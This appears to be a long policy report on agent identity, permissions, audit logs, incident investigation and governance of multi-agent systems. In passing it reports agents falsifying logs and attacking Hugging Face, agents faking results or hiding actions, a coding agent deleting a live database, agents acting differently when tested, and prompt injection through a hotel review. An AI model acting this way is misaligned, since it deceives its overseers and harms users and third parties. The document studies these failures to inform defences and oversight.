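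Another danger is a "confused deputy", an agent that someone tricks into misusing its real authority, for example through a prompt injection in a hotel review. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help, because the identity is genuine. As with AP2, ordinary code can enforce the agent's spending limit but can't stop it from wasting money within that limit.

Inside one company, a single server can issue all three tokens. The agents in this chain belong to three companies, so even with a common token format, each company has to decide whether to trust a token from somebody else's server.

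### Withdrawing permission

If the traveller calls off the trip at noon but the assistant's permission can't be revoked before it expires at midnight, the assistant can go on booking until then.

The server could instead give the assistant a token that lasts five minutes and renew it until she cancels. The assistant would then lose access by 12:05 at the latest, but the server would have more work to do. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov says some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. A hundred agents with five-minute tokens need 100 × 12 = 1,200 renewals an hour, which is easy to handle for one customer but adds up over millions.

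Chains can lengthen the delay. If each company issues a fresh five-minute token without checking back, the assistant can hire the travel agent just before 12:05, and the travel agent can hire the payment agent just before 12:10. The payment could then go through as late as 12:15. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from would bring the limit back to 12:05.

Alternatively, the card company could ask the traveller's identity provider whether the permission is still valid before taking the money. This closes the gap almost completely, but the payment fails whenever the identity provider is offline, and the provider learns about every purchase she makes.

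None of these methods reverses a completed payment. The traveller needs a refund or the kind of cancellation window that Reid and colleagues suggest.

Companies also have to withdraw identities that nobody needs any more. Kantara's list of risks includes "orphaned" identities that remain after a company retires an agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker could find and use. It also includes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. For example, an assistant's maker might replace its language model, and the airline would still trust the assistant because of checks it ran on the old model. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, could handle agents' identities too. But a deletion works only if every company that accepted the identity acts on it.

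### Tracing a mistake

Suppose the traveller cancels a week later and learns that her ticket is non-refundable. An investigator could compare what each agent received with what it did next:

| Agent | Instruction it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Refundable return to Lisbon, under 400 euros | Passed on the same instruction |
| Travel agent | Refundable return to Lisbon, under 400 euros | Ordered a non-refundable return for 372 euros and asked for payment |
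| Payment agent | Pay 372 euros for order 4471 | Paid 372 euros |

The mistake happened at the travel company. The investigator can establish this only if all three companies use the same reference number for the job and each record includes the time, the agent's identity and the permission it relied on. Each agent should also sign the instructions it sends. Otherwise the travel company could claim that the assistant never asked for a refundable ticket, and the investigator would have only the two companies' conflicting logs.

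The records also have to be hard to change afterwards. A common method is to store a hash, or digital fingerprint, with each entry:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the function that produces the fingerprint, or hash. Altering the third entry changes its hash and every hash after it. The company that owns the log could still alter an entry and recalculate all the affected hashes. The method therefore protects against the owner only if somebody else, such as the other two companies, regularly receives a copy of the latest hash.

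The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could falsify its record, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

Booth and colleagues also asked how agents could record their intent. A statement of intent might help an investigator see why the travel agent chose the wrong fare, but a language model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, so the statement is much weaker evidence than the signed instruction.

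Even a perfect record can't show who was right if the two companies define "refundable" differently.

### Ten tenets and an unfinished guide

On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should intervene when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. The system should also keep a record that the agent can't alter and that shows any tampering.

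These principles fit the Lisbon chain well, but they are not yet instructions an engineer could follow. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. The NCCoE plans to build demonstrations and publish a practice guide with example designs. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

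The February paper limited the first stage to agents inside companies, on the grounds that a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they use. It left out "external agents from untrusted sources". NIST has since added consumer uses, and the October tenets cover them. But an airline that gets a request from an assistant it has never dealt with faces the problem the paper postponed. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that companies have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a person.

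The replies to NIST were divided over whether to adapt existing identity standards or replace them, and Galluzzo says more favoured adapting them. Kantara's experience supports replacing them, since its working group began by extending its list of identity risks to cover agents and ended up writing a separate one. For the Lisbon chain, adapting seems better because most of the parts exist and companies already run them. The hardest remaining question is which companies trust which issuers, and it would also arise under a new standard.

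### Identifiers that describe an agent's record

A token showing that an agent may spend 372 euros doesn't show whether the agent has a history of buying the wrong thing, or whom to call if it won't stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a way to provide such information. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own identity as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, which might include safety certificates or a contact who could shut the system down.

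The airline could use such an identifier to check for a certificate before a sale, and an investigator could use it to find out who ran the agent if something went wrong. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can have a large effect, such as those that make payments or contact people. They expect that companies dealing with AI systems could encourage adoption by asking for identifiers.

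*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and a partly different group, treats identifiers as part of a larger set of shared tools outside the agents. Some of these tools attribute actions to an agent or its user, including "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. Others shape how agents deal with one another, or help people detect and undo harm, for example through incident reports and ways to reverse an agent's actions. They argue that training an agent to behave well gives no assurance to a stranger who has to deal with it. The airline didn't train the assistant and can't inspect it, so it needs something it can check from outside.

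NIST's project is narrower. The February paper lists identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and data tracking among its areas of interest, but not certificates of good behaviour or incident histories. Starting with these areas is probably reasonable, because a bad record means little if an agent can drop its identity and return under another. But an airline that follows NIST's principles will know whose agent it is dealing with without knowing whether the agent is likely to behave well.

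### Privacy, small developers and forged identities

If the traveller's assistant shows the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer, the three can combine their records and learn things she never told any of them. A government could demand the same data. People already leave such trails online, but an assistant that handles most of someone's errands would leave a much fuller one.

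Engineers can partly solve this problem. OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, already lets the identity provider give the assistant a different identifier for each company. The assistant can also prove a single fact, such as permission to spend 400 euros, without revealing who granted it. An investigator who needs the traveller's name would then have to ask the identity provider, and the law could require a court order first. These measures protect her privacy much better from the pharmacy than from the identity provider, which may still see which companies her assistant contacts. Engineers can't remove the privacy risk completely, because a record that lets an investigator trace every step of a mistake also shows her whole trip.

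Some proposals involve biometrics. iProov has released open-source software that checks for a live face before an agent takes an important action. It argues that an agent can use a stored password or passkey but can't supply a live face. A face check would also make a stronger record of consent than a click. However, iProov sells face-checking technology, and a leak of face data is more serious than a leaked password because people can't replace their faces.

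Small developers worry about the cost of certification. A certificate costing 20,000 euros a year would come to a fifth of a cent per user for an assistant with ten million users, but 20 euros per user for one with a thousand, which could easily be more than the developer earns from each of them. Large companies could also come to decide whose certificates count, as Google may on Android.

The usual reply is that requirements should match the risk. An agent that spends 400 euros should meet much stricter requirements than one that reads a timetable, which needs no identity. Biometric Update reports that NIST wants organisations to apply its tenets in this way, and Chan and colleagues also single out high-impact uses. OAuth and similar standards are free to use, so the technology isn't a great barrier. The reply is weaker if websites don't distinguish between agents by risk. An airline may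 find it simpler to block every unknown agent than to work out which ones will only read the timetable.

A fraudster can also get a valid identity by stealing a key, lying to a careless issuer or registering a thousand agents through a shell company. Linking each agent to a legally responsible person would help, because a fraudster who discarded one agent would still face the consequences. Issuers could limit how many agents one person registers, and companies could stop accepting an issuer that makes too many mistakes. A determined criminal would still find an issuer in a country that doesn't check. These measures make fraud harder but don't prevent it, and identity checks at banks achieve little more than that.

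A system of agent identifiers cannot detect agents that don't use it. A visitor without an identifier may be a person or an agent posing as one. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's working group, calls this one of the biggest risks. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity showed that a developer that expects to be blocked has good reason to omit the identifier. Fisher and Galluzzo say that the secure method will also have to be easy for consumers, or people will keep sharing passwords.

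### Who writes which standard

NIST mostly relies on standards that other bodies write, and its project is meant to send them suggestions. The main ones are:

| Body | Subject | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Limited access (OAuth), identities for running software (WIMSE) | OAuth 2.0 in wide use, WIMSE still emerging | No |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Digital certificates that a holder can show to anyone (verifiable credentials) | Published, with a community group on agent protocols at an earlier stage | No |
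| OpenID Foundation | Sign-in (OpenID Connect), requests for access decisions (AuthZEN) | OpenID Connect in wide use, a group on AI agents active | No |
| ISO/IEC | How organisations manage AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Published in 2023, not specific to agents | Only through laws or contracts |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Certificates that link a key to a name (X.509, shared with ISO/IEC) | In wide use, older than AI agents | Only if national law adopts it |
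| China's national standards system | Agent interconnection | A separate national effort | Only for standards issued as mandatory |

Several groups are working on the same questions. The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI and identity published a white paper in October 2025, four months before NIST's concept paper. In its reply to the security consultation, OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed control people expect over agents and the identity systems they have installed. The Coalition for Secure AI published an industry guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), on 20 March, while NIST was still collecting comments on the same subject. The FIDO Alliance, which now looks after AP2, is studying how to give agents credentials linked to their users, and the Agentic AI Foundation has a working group on identity and trust.

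Some of this overlap is useful, because nobody yet knows which design will work best and the groups can learn from one another's mistakes. But the overlap becomes expensive if an assistant needs one form of identity for payments, another for travel companies and a third for China. Small developers would find this hardest, since they have the fewest engineers.

Nobody seems to be responsible for some other questions. A signed permission can include the word "refundable", but these standards don't define it for airlines. They let a company accept another company's tokens, but they don't specify which issuers deserve that trust, or who has to pass on a cancellation when a chain crosses three companies. They also don't specify who bears a loss. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference this autumn that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes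 from credit card rules, and that long-term trust will need regulation. Older law also covers delegation, but lawyers developed it for human representatives such as estate agents.

Access to the records may be the most awkward gap. In the Lisbon chain, the travel company holds the log that shows its own mistake. A technical standard can specify what the log should contain, but only a contract or a law can require the company to hand it over.

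## Proposals for shared rules and coordination bodies

A booking marketplace can require the travel company to hand over its log as a condition of membership, and a court can order it to, but an airline that met the company's agent on the open web can only ask for the log. Reid and colleagues examine many failures of AI agents in this way. For each, they list measures that could help and who can take them: the company that deployed the agent, the organisations that share a set of rules, or whoever builds public infrastructure.

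### One wrong fare rule in three settings

Suppose one of an airline's agents wrongly records that every fare to Lisbon is refundable, and other agents begin to rely on that record.

If the airline runs all the agents (a singular setting), it can deal with the error on its own. It can require every entry in a shared file to show which agent wrote it and on what evidence. It can also check finished work against the official fare rules and restore the files to an earlier state.

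Such errors can still be hard to correct. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the group used models from different companies, a common precaution against shared errors.

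In a federated setting, the airline sells through a booking marketplace, and other members' assistants copy the wrong rule. The airline can correct its own agents but can't see who copied the rule or change their records. The marketplace, however, can require members to report such errors to one another and take part in joint tests. Its software can also tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag attached as agents pass the data on, a technique called taint tracing. The marketplace can then find the bookings that relied on the wrong rule.

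In an open setting, the rule ends up in a public travel-data tool that any agent can find and use. The tool's publisher can withdraw it, and the directory that lists it can remove it, but neither can reach the agents that have already copied the rule. Each company can protect itself only by treating whatever an outside tool returns as unverified. The tool may also lack an attentive publisher. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship in tools on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI-written tools can have careful human owners, but nobody guarantees that they do.

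### Gaps that no single organisation can close

Some of the remaining problems can only be solved if many organisations act together. An exchange can pause its own market, but if a corrupted tool spreads through several directories and marketplaces, their operators would all have to stop it at about the same time. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought these operators together to arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its pause cost other companies money.

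Nobody can see everything agents do on the open web, either. A marketplace operator can see a thousand agents switch supplier in the same minute, but a company on the open web sees only its own agents. A shared reputation system could at least help strangers decide whom to trust. It would have to resist fake identities and correct for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise reports. Reid and colleagues found no system in use that did both.

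Competition may also make agents' messages harder to read. Agents might coordinate faster in compressed formats that people can't follow, so a developer that insists on plain language could lose business to competitors that allow those formats.

Many agents can each act reasonably and still cause harm together, which leaves no obvious culprit. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. This could work for a team that one business assembled, but it seems less suited to a thousand assistants whose owners have never met, because such a group has no assets to pay damages and no directors to answer for it.

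Reid and colleagues map these gaps but don't recommend laws to fill them. They also assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction, so their analysis leaves out interactions solely between private assistants, which may be governed even less.

### A partly separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses ways to keep problems among agents from spreading to everyone else. It uses "permeability" to mean how much agents' markets and the human economy affect each other, and predicts that a highly permeable agent economy will emerge by default.

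One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose thousands of assistants bid for hotel rooms and, by reacting to one another, push the price of a room from 100 credits to 10,000. An owner who can freely buy credits at one euro each could lose 10,000 euros. If purchases are limited to 200 euros' worth of credits per owner per day, an owner who started the day with no credits can lose at most 200 euros that day.

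The paper also suggests giving every user's agent the same starting budget, so that rich users can't simply outbid poor ones for shared resources such as computing time. It acknowledges that a more capable agent would still bid more skilfully, so equal budgets wouldn't remove the advantage Opus had over Haiku in Project Deal.

Automated monitors would watch these markets for fraud and instability. A second automated system could freeze a suspicious account or transaction, and people would review only the hardest cases. Regulators could revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials and might outlaw transactions with unregistered agents.

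Like the post filters on Moltbook, automatic freezing would catch many harmless cases. Suppose 1,000 agents out of a million are compromised, and the monitor flags 95% of them but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would freeze 950 compromised agents and 4,995 harmless ones. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take a person about 990 hours, so most owners would depend on another automated system to release their agents.

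The strongest objection to separation is that it removes much of the value. *Virtual Agent Economies* concedes that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. A traveller wants a real room and the hotel wants real money, but each exchange between the agent and human economies can also spread trouble. No single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on what everyone else connects. A marketplace that accepted only credits could lose its customers to one that took bank cards. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to complete purchases with their cards.

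Separation is more realistic in a trial. The paper recommends supervised pilots limited to jobs such as running a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. These could test whether automatic freezes work before anyone relies on them in a larger market. However, a pilot with cooperative participants would reveal little about how fraudsters would respond.

### Testing agents in groups before release

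Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They propose testing whether agents collude, manipulate one another or override safeguards when they interact. They also want longer simulations and studies of how well the results match real use.

Reid and colleagues cite two results that a test of one agent at a time would miss. In one study, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In another, groups of agents managing simulated fisheries and pastures quickly used up the shared resource in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

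Testers can also introduce faults into a group test on purpose, such as making one agent unavailable or having two tools return contradictory results, to see whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse. Members of a marketplace could test their real agents together in a shared environment. If a company's partners refuse to take part, it can test against imitations of their agents, but these may behave differently from the originals.

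Testing every combination of AI models is impractical. Twenty models form 190 pairs but 15,504 groups of five. Agents also respond differently each time, so each group would need repeated tests, and running every group of five 20 times would take 310,080 simulations. Testers would have to choose a sample and might miss a combination that fails.

A more serious objection is that passing a test offers little assurance about how an agent will behave with agents the testers never included. Testers can show that an agent is able to cheat, but they can't show that it never will, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. The mix of agents it meets may also change within months. A failed test is more informative, since it gives the developer a specific problem to fix before release.

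Group tests can be dangerous too. A test that deliberately brings capable agents together would need stronger isolation than OpenAI had in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers already run simulations of this kind, and Reid and colleagues report that several initiatives are developing shared test environments. Requiring group tests before release is still a proposal.

### Independent investigation of serious incidents

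Some failures will get past any test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. Companies would investigate the most serious incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

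Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the company's planned fix addresses it.

This requires far more access than a company's report provides. METR's list includes running the models, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also remove part of the training data to see how that part had influenced the model.

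The argument for investigating this deeply is that a repair may otherwise address only the symptom. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal service, for example, the agents soon had a new message board. Investigating why they kept seeking one another out might have led to a different fix.

There are many incidents to investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by faking results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and unpublished information to the report. Judging how common such behaviour is would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

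The plan is weak mainly because it depends on companies' consent. A company that invites investigators risks bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids both. A law requiring investigation after serious incidents would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, though it would need to protect secrets that could help attackers.

METR has an interest in getting the wide access it demands, because it would probably carry out some of the investigations. Still, the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt supports METR's demand, because it didn't cover the earlier training, which may be part of the cause.

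Investigations are also slow. The Decoder reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, while METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Investigators could publish the basic facts sooner in a narrower first report, but even that would mainly help prevent the next incident. Some investigations already happen by invitation, but routine investigations with access to training data are only a proposal.

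### Sharing incidents and threats

Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Public collections of incidents include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But Reid and colleagues note that these record only harms that are already public. The best-known cases are therefore dramatic ones, such as a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database. Companies discover subtler failures internally and have little reason to publish them.

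In conventional cybersecurity, emergency response teams coordinate warnings among organisations. Under a similar arrangement for agents, a company that finds a malicious instruction might tell other companies what it looks like, which tools it came through and how to block it.

The July attack illustrates the benefit. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had sent technical traces of the attack to every major developer on 13 July, the day it locked the agents out, OpenAI might have recognised its agents several days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, whose operators could have used the extra time to respond.

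The strongest objection to reporting failures is that it embarrasses the company that reports while its competitors get most of the benefit. Making reports compulsory and keeping company names confidential would reduce this problem, but would make it harder for the public to know which products to avoid. A detailed warning can help attackers as well as defenders. Companies would also need to keep prices and sales plans out of the exchange, because sharing them could make collusion easier.

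Another reason for governments to share information is to keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might think it was deliberate, and a direct line would let the US government explain quickly. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

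Such an announcement is a pledge and doesn't show that either government will promptly report an embarrassing incident. Neither can easily check the other's account, and a full description of a weakness would also show a rival how to exploit it. The channel may therefore be more useful for preventing misunderstandings than for exchanging technical details.

### The powers each proposal needs

In this table, "no" means that the proposal could work without the power.

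| Proposal | Status | See records | Set admission rules | Suspend an agent | Pause a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly separate economy | Proposed | Yes, continuously | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group testing | Exists in research, proposed as a condition of release | Test records | Yes | If it fails a later test | No |
| Independent investigation | Exists by invitation, proposed as routine | Yes, including training data | No | No | No |
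| Incident and threat sharing | Public databases exist, US–China channel pledged | Only the reports members must make | For its own members | No | No |

Investigation and sharing would be the easiest to introduce because they need the least power over other people's agents, but they also do the least to stop a failure that is already spreading. Only the separate economy includes a way to stop such a failure, and it needs all four powers.

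### Industry, national and international bodies

| | Industry body | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds on a network it runs, months for new rules | Months or years, less with emergency powers | Usually years |
| Expertise | Engineers who build the systems | Must hire or borrow experts | Depends on experts from member countries |
| Independence | Weak if its members fund it | Stronger, but open to political pressure | Not tied to one company, but dependent on governments' consent |
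| Reach | Its own members | Companies that operate in the country | Many countries, usually through their national laws |

An industry body is well suited to imposing a pause that has to happen within seconds, like the Chicago exchange's in 2010. A regulator that had to study the data first would have acted too late. But an industry body is a poor choice for investigating the companies that fund it, because it would have to publish findings that embarrass them.

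National regulators can compel a company to hand over records or open its products, though appeals can delay the result. The European Commission, which acts for 27 countries but works much like a national regulator here, did this with Google. But regulators' power largely stops at the border. If a traveller in France uses an American assistant to book through a company in Singapore, no national regulator can easily get the logs from all three countries.

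Reid and colleagues use a flight from Sydney to Singapore to show how the levels can fit together. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Countries could govern agents in a similar way, with common definitions and reporting duties that each country enforces at home. These would be harder to agree on than aviation rules, because governments that compete over AI may not want the same limits.

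### Whether to build early, and how much to centralise

Reid and colleagues argue for building shared infrastructure while open settings are still forming. They say identity systems, monitoring and ways to halt a spreading failure are easier to build now and may be impossible to add once agents operate at scale. Informal habits, like insecure protocols, are hard to change once many agents depend on them.

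The argument for waiting is that early rules can protect companies that are already large, because they can send engineers to every committee and pay for tests that a five-person start-up can't afford. Early rules may also lock in the wrong design, and a law would be much harder to correct than a protocol such as MCP.

But large companies also benefit when there are no common rules, because they can set the terms of access themselves, as Google and Amazon have tried to do. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for open standards to prevent "walled gardens", in which agents from different providers can't communicate. The effect on competition therefore depends on the rule. An open message format lets small developers enter the market, but a compulsory group test may keep them out unless somebody else pays for the test environment. Legislators could match the requirements to the risk, as with identity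 certificates.

Centralisation creates other risks. If every agent had to check with one worldwide body before each purchase, a failure of the body's servers would stop all trade between agents. Anyone who stole the body's keys could shut down a competitor's agents or approve fraudulent ones, and a government that controlled it could cut off the agents of a newspaper it disliked. Reid and colleagues add that agents might attack or capture the infrastructure meant to verify them.

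For agents that draw on a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger automatic limits, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. This secrecy would also make abuse by the operator harder to detect, because a company whose agents were stopped would have no way to check whether it had been treated fairly. An outside auditor who could see the thresholds would help.

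Reid and colleagues call the alternative polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate side by side and companies choose which to join. If one fails or abuses its power, the others continue. But a dishonest operator can pick the most lenient authority or join none, and nobody can stop every agent at once.

Each network operator could keep its own pause switch and receive warnings through a shared channel. A pause could expire after a few minutes unless a person renewed it, which would limit the harm from accidental or abusive pauses. But a failure could keep spreading through the networks whose operators were slowest to respond.
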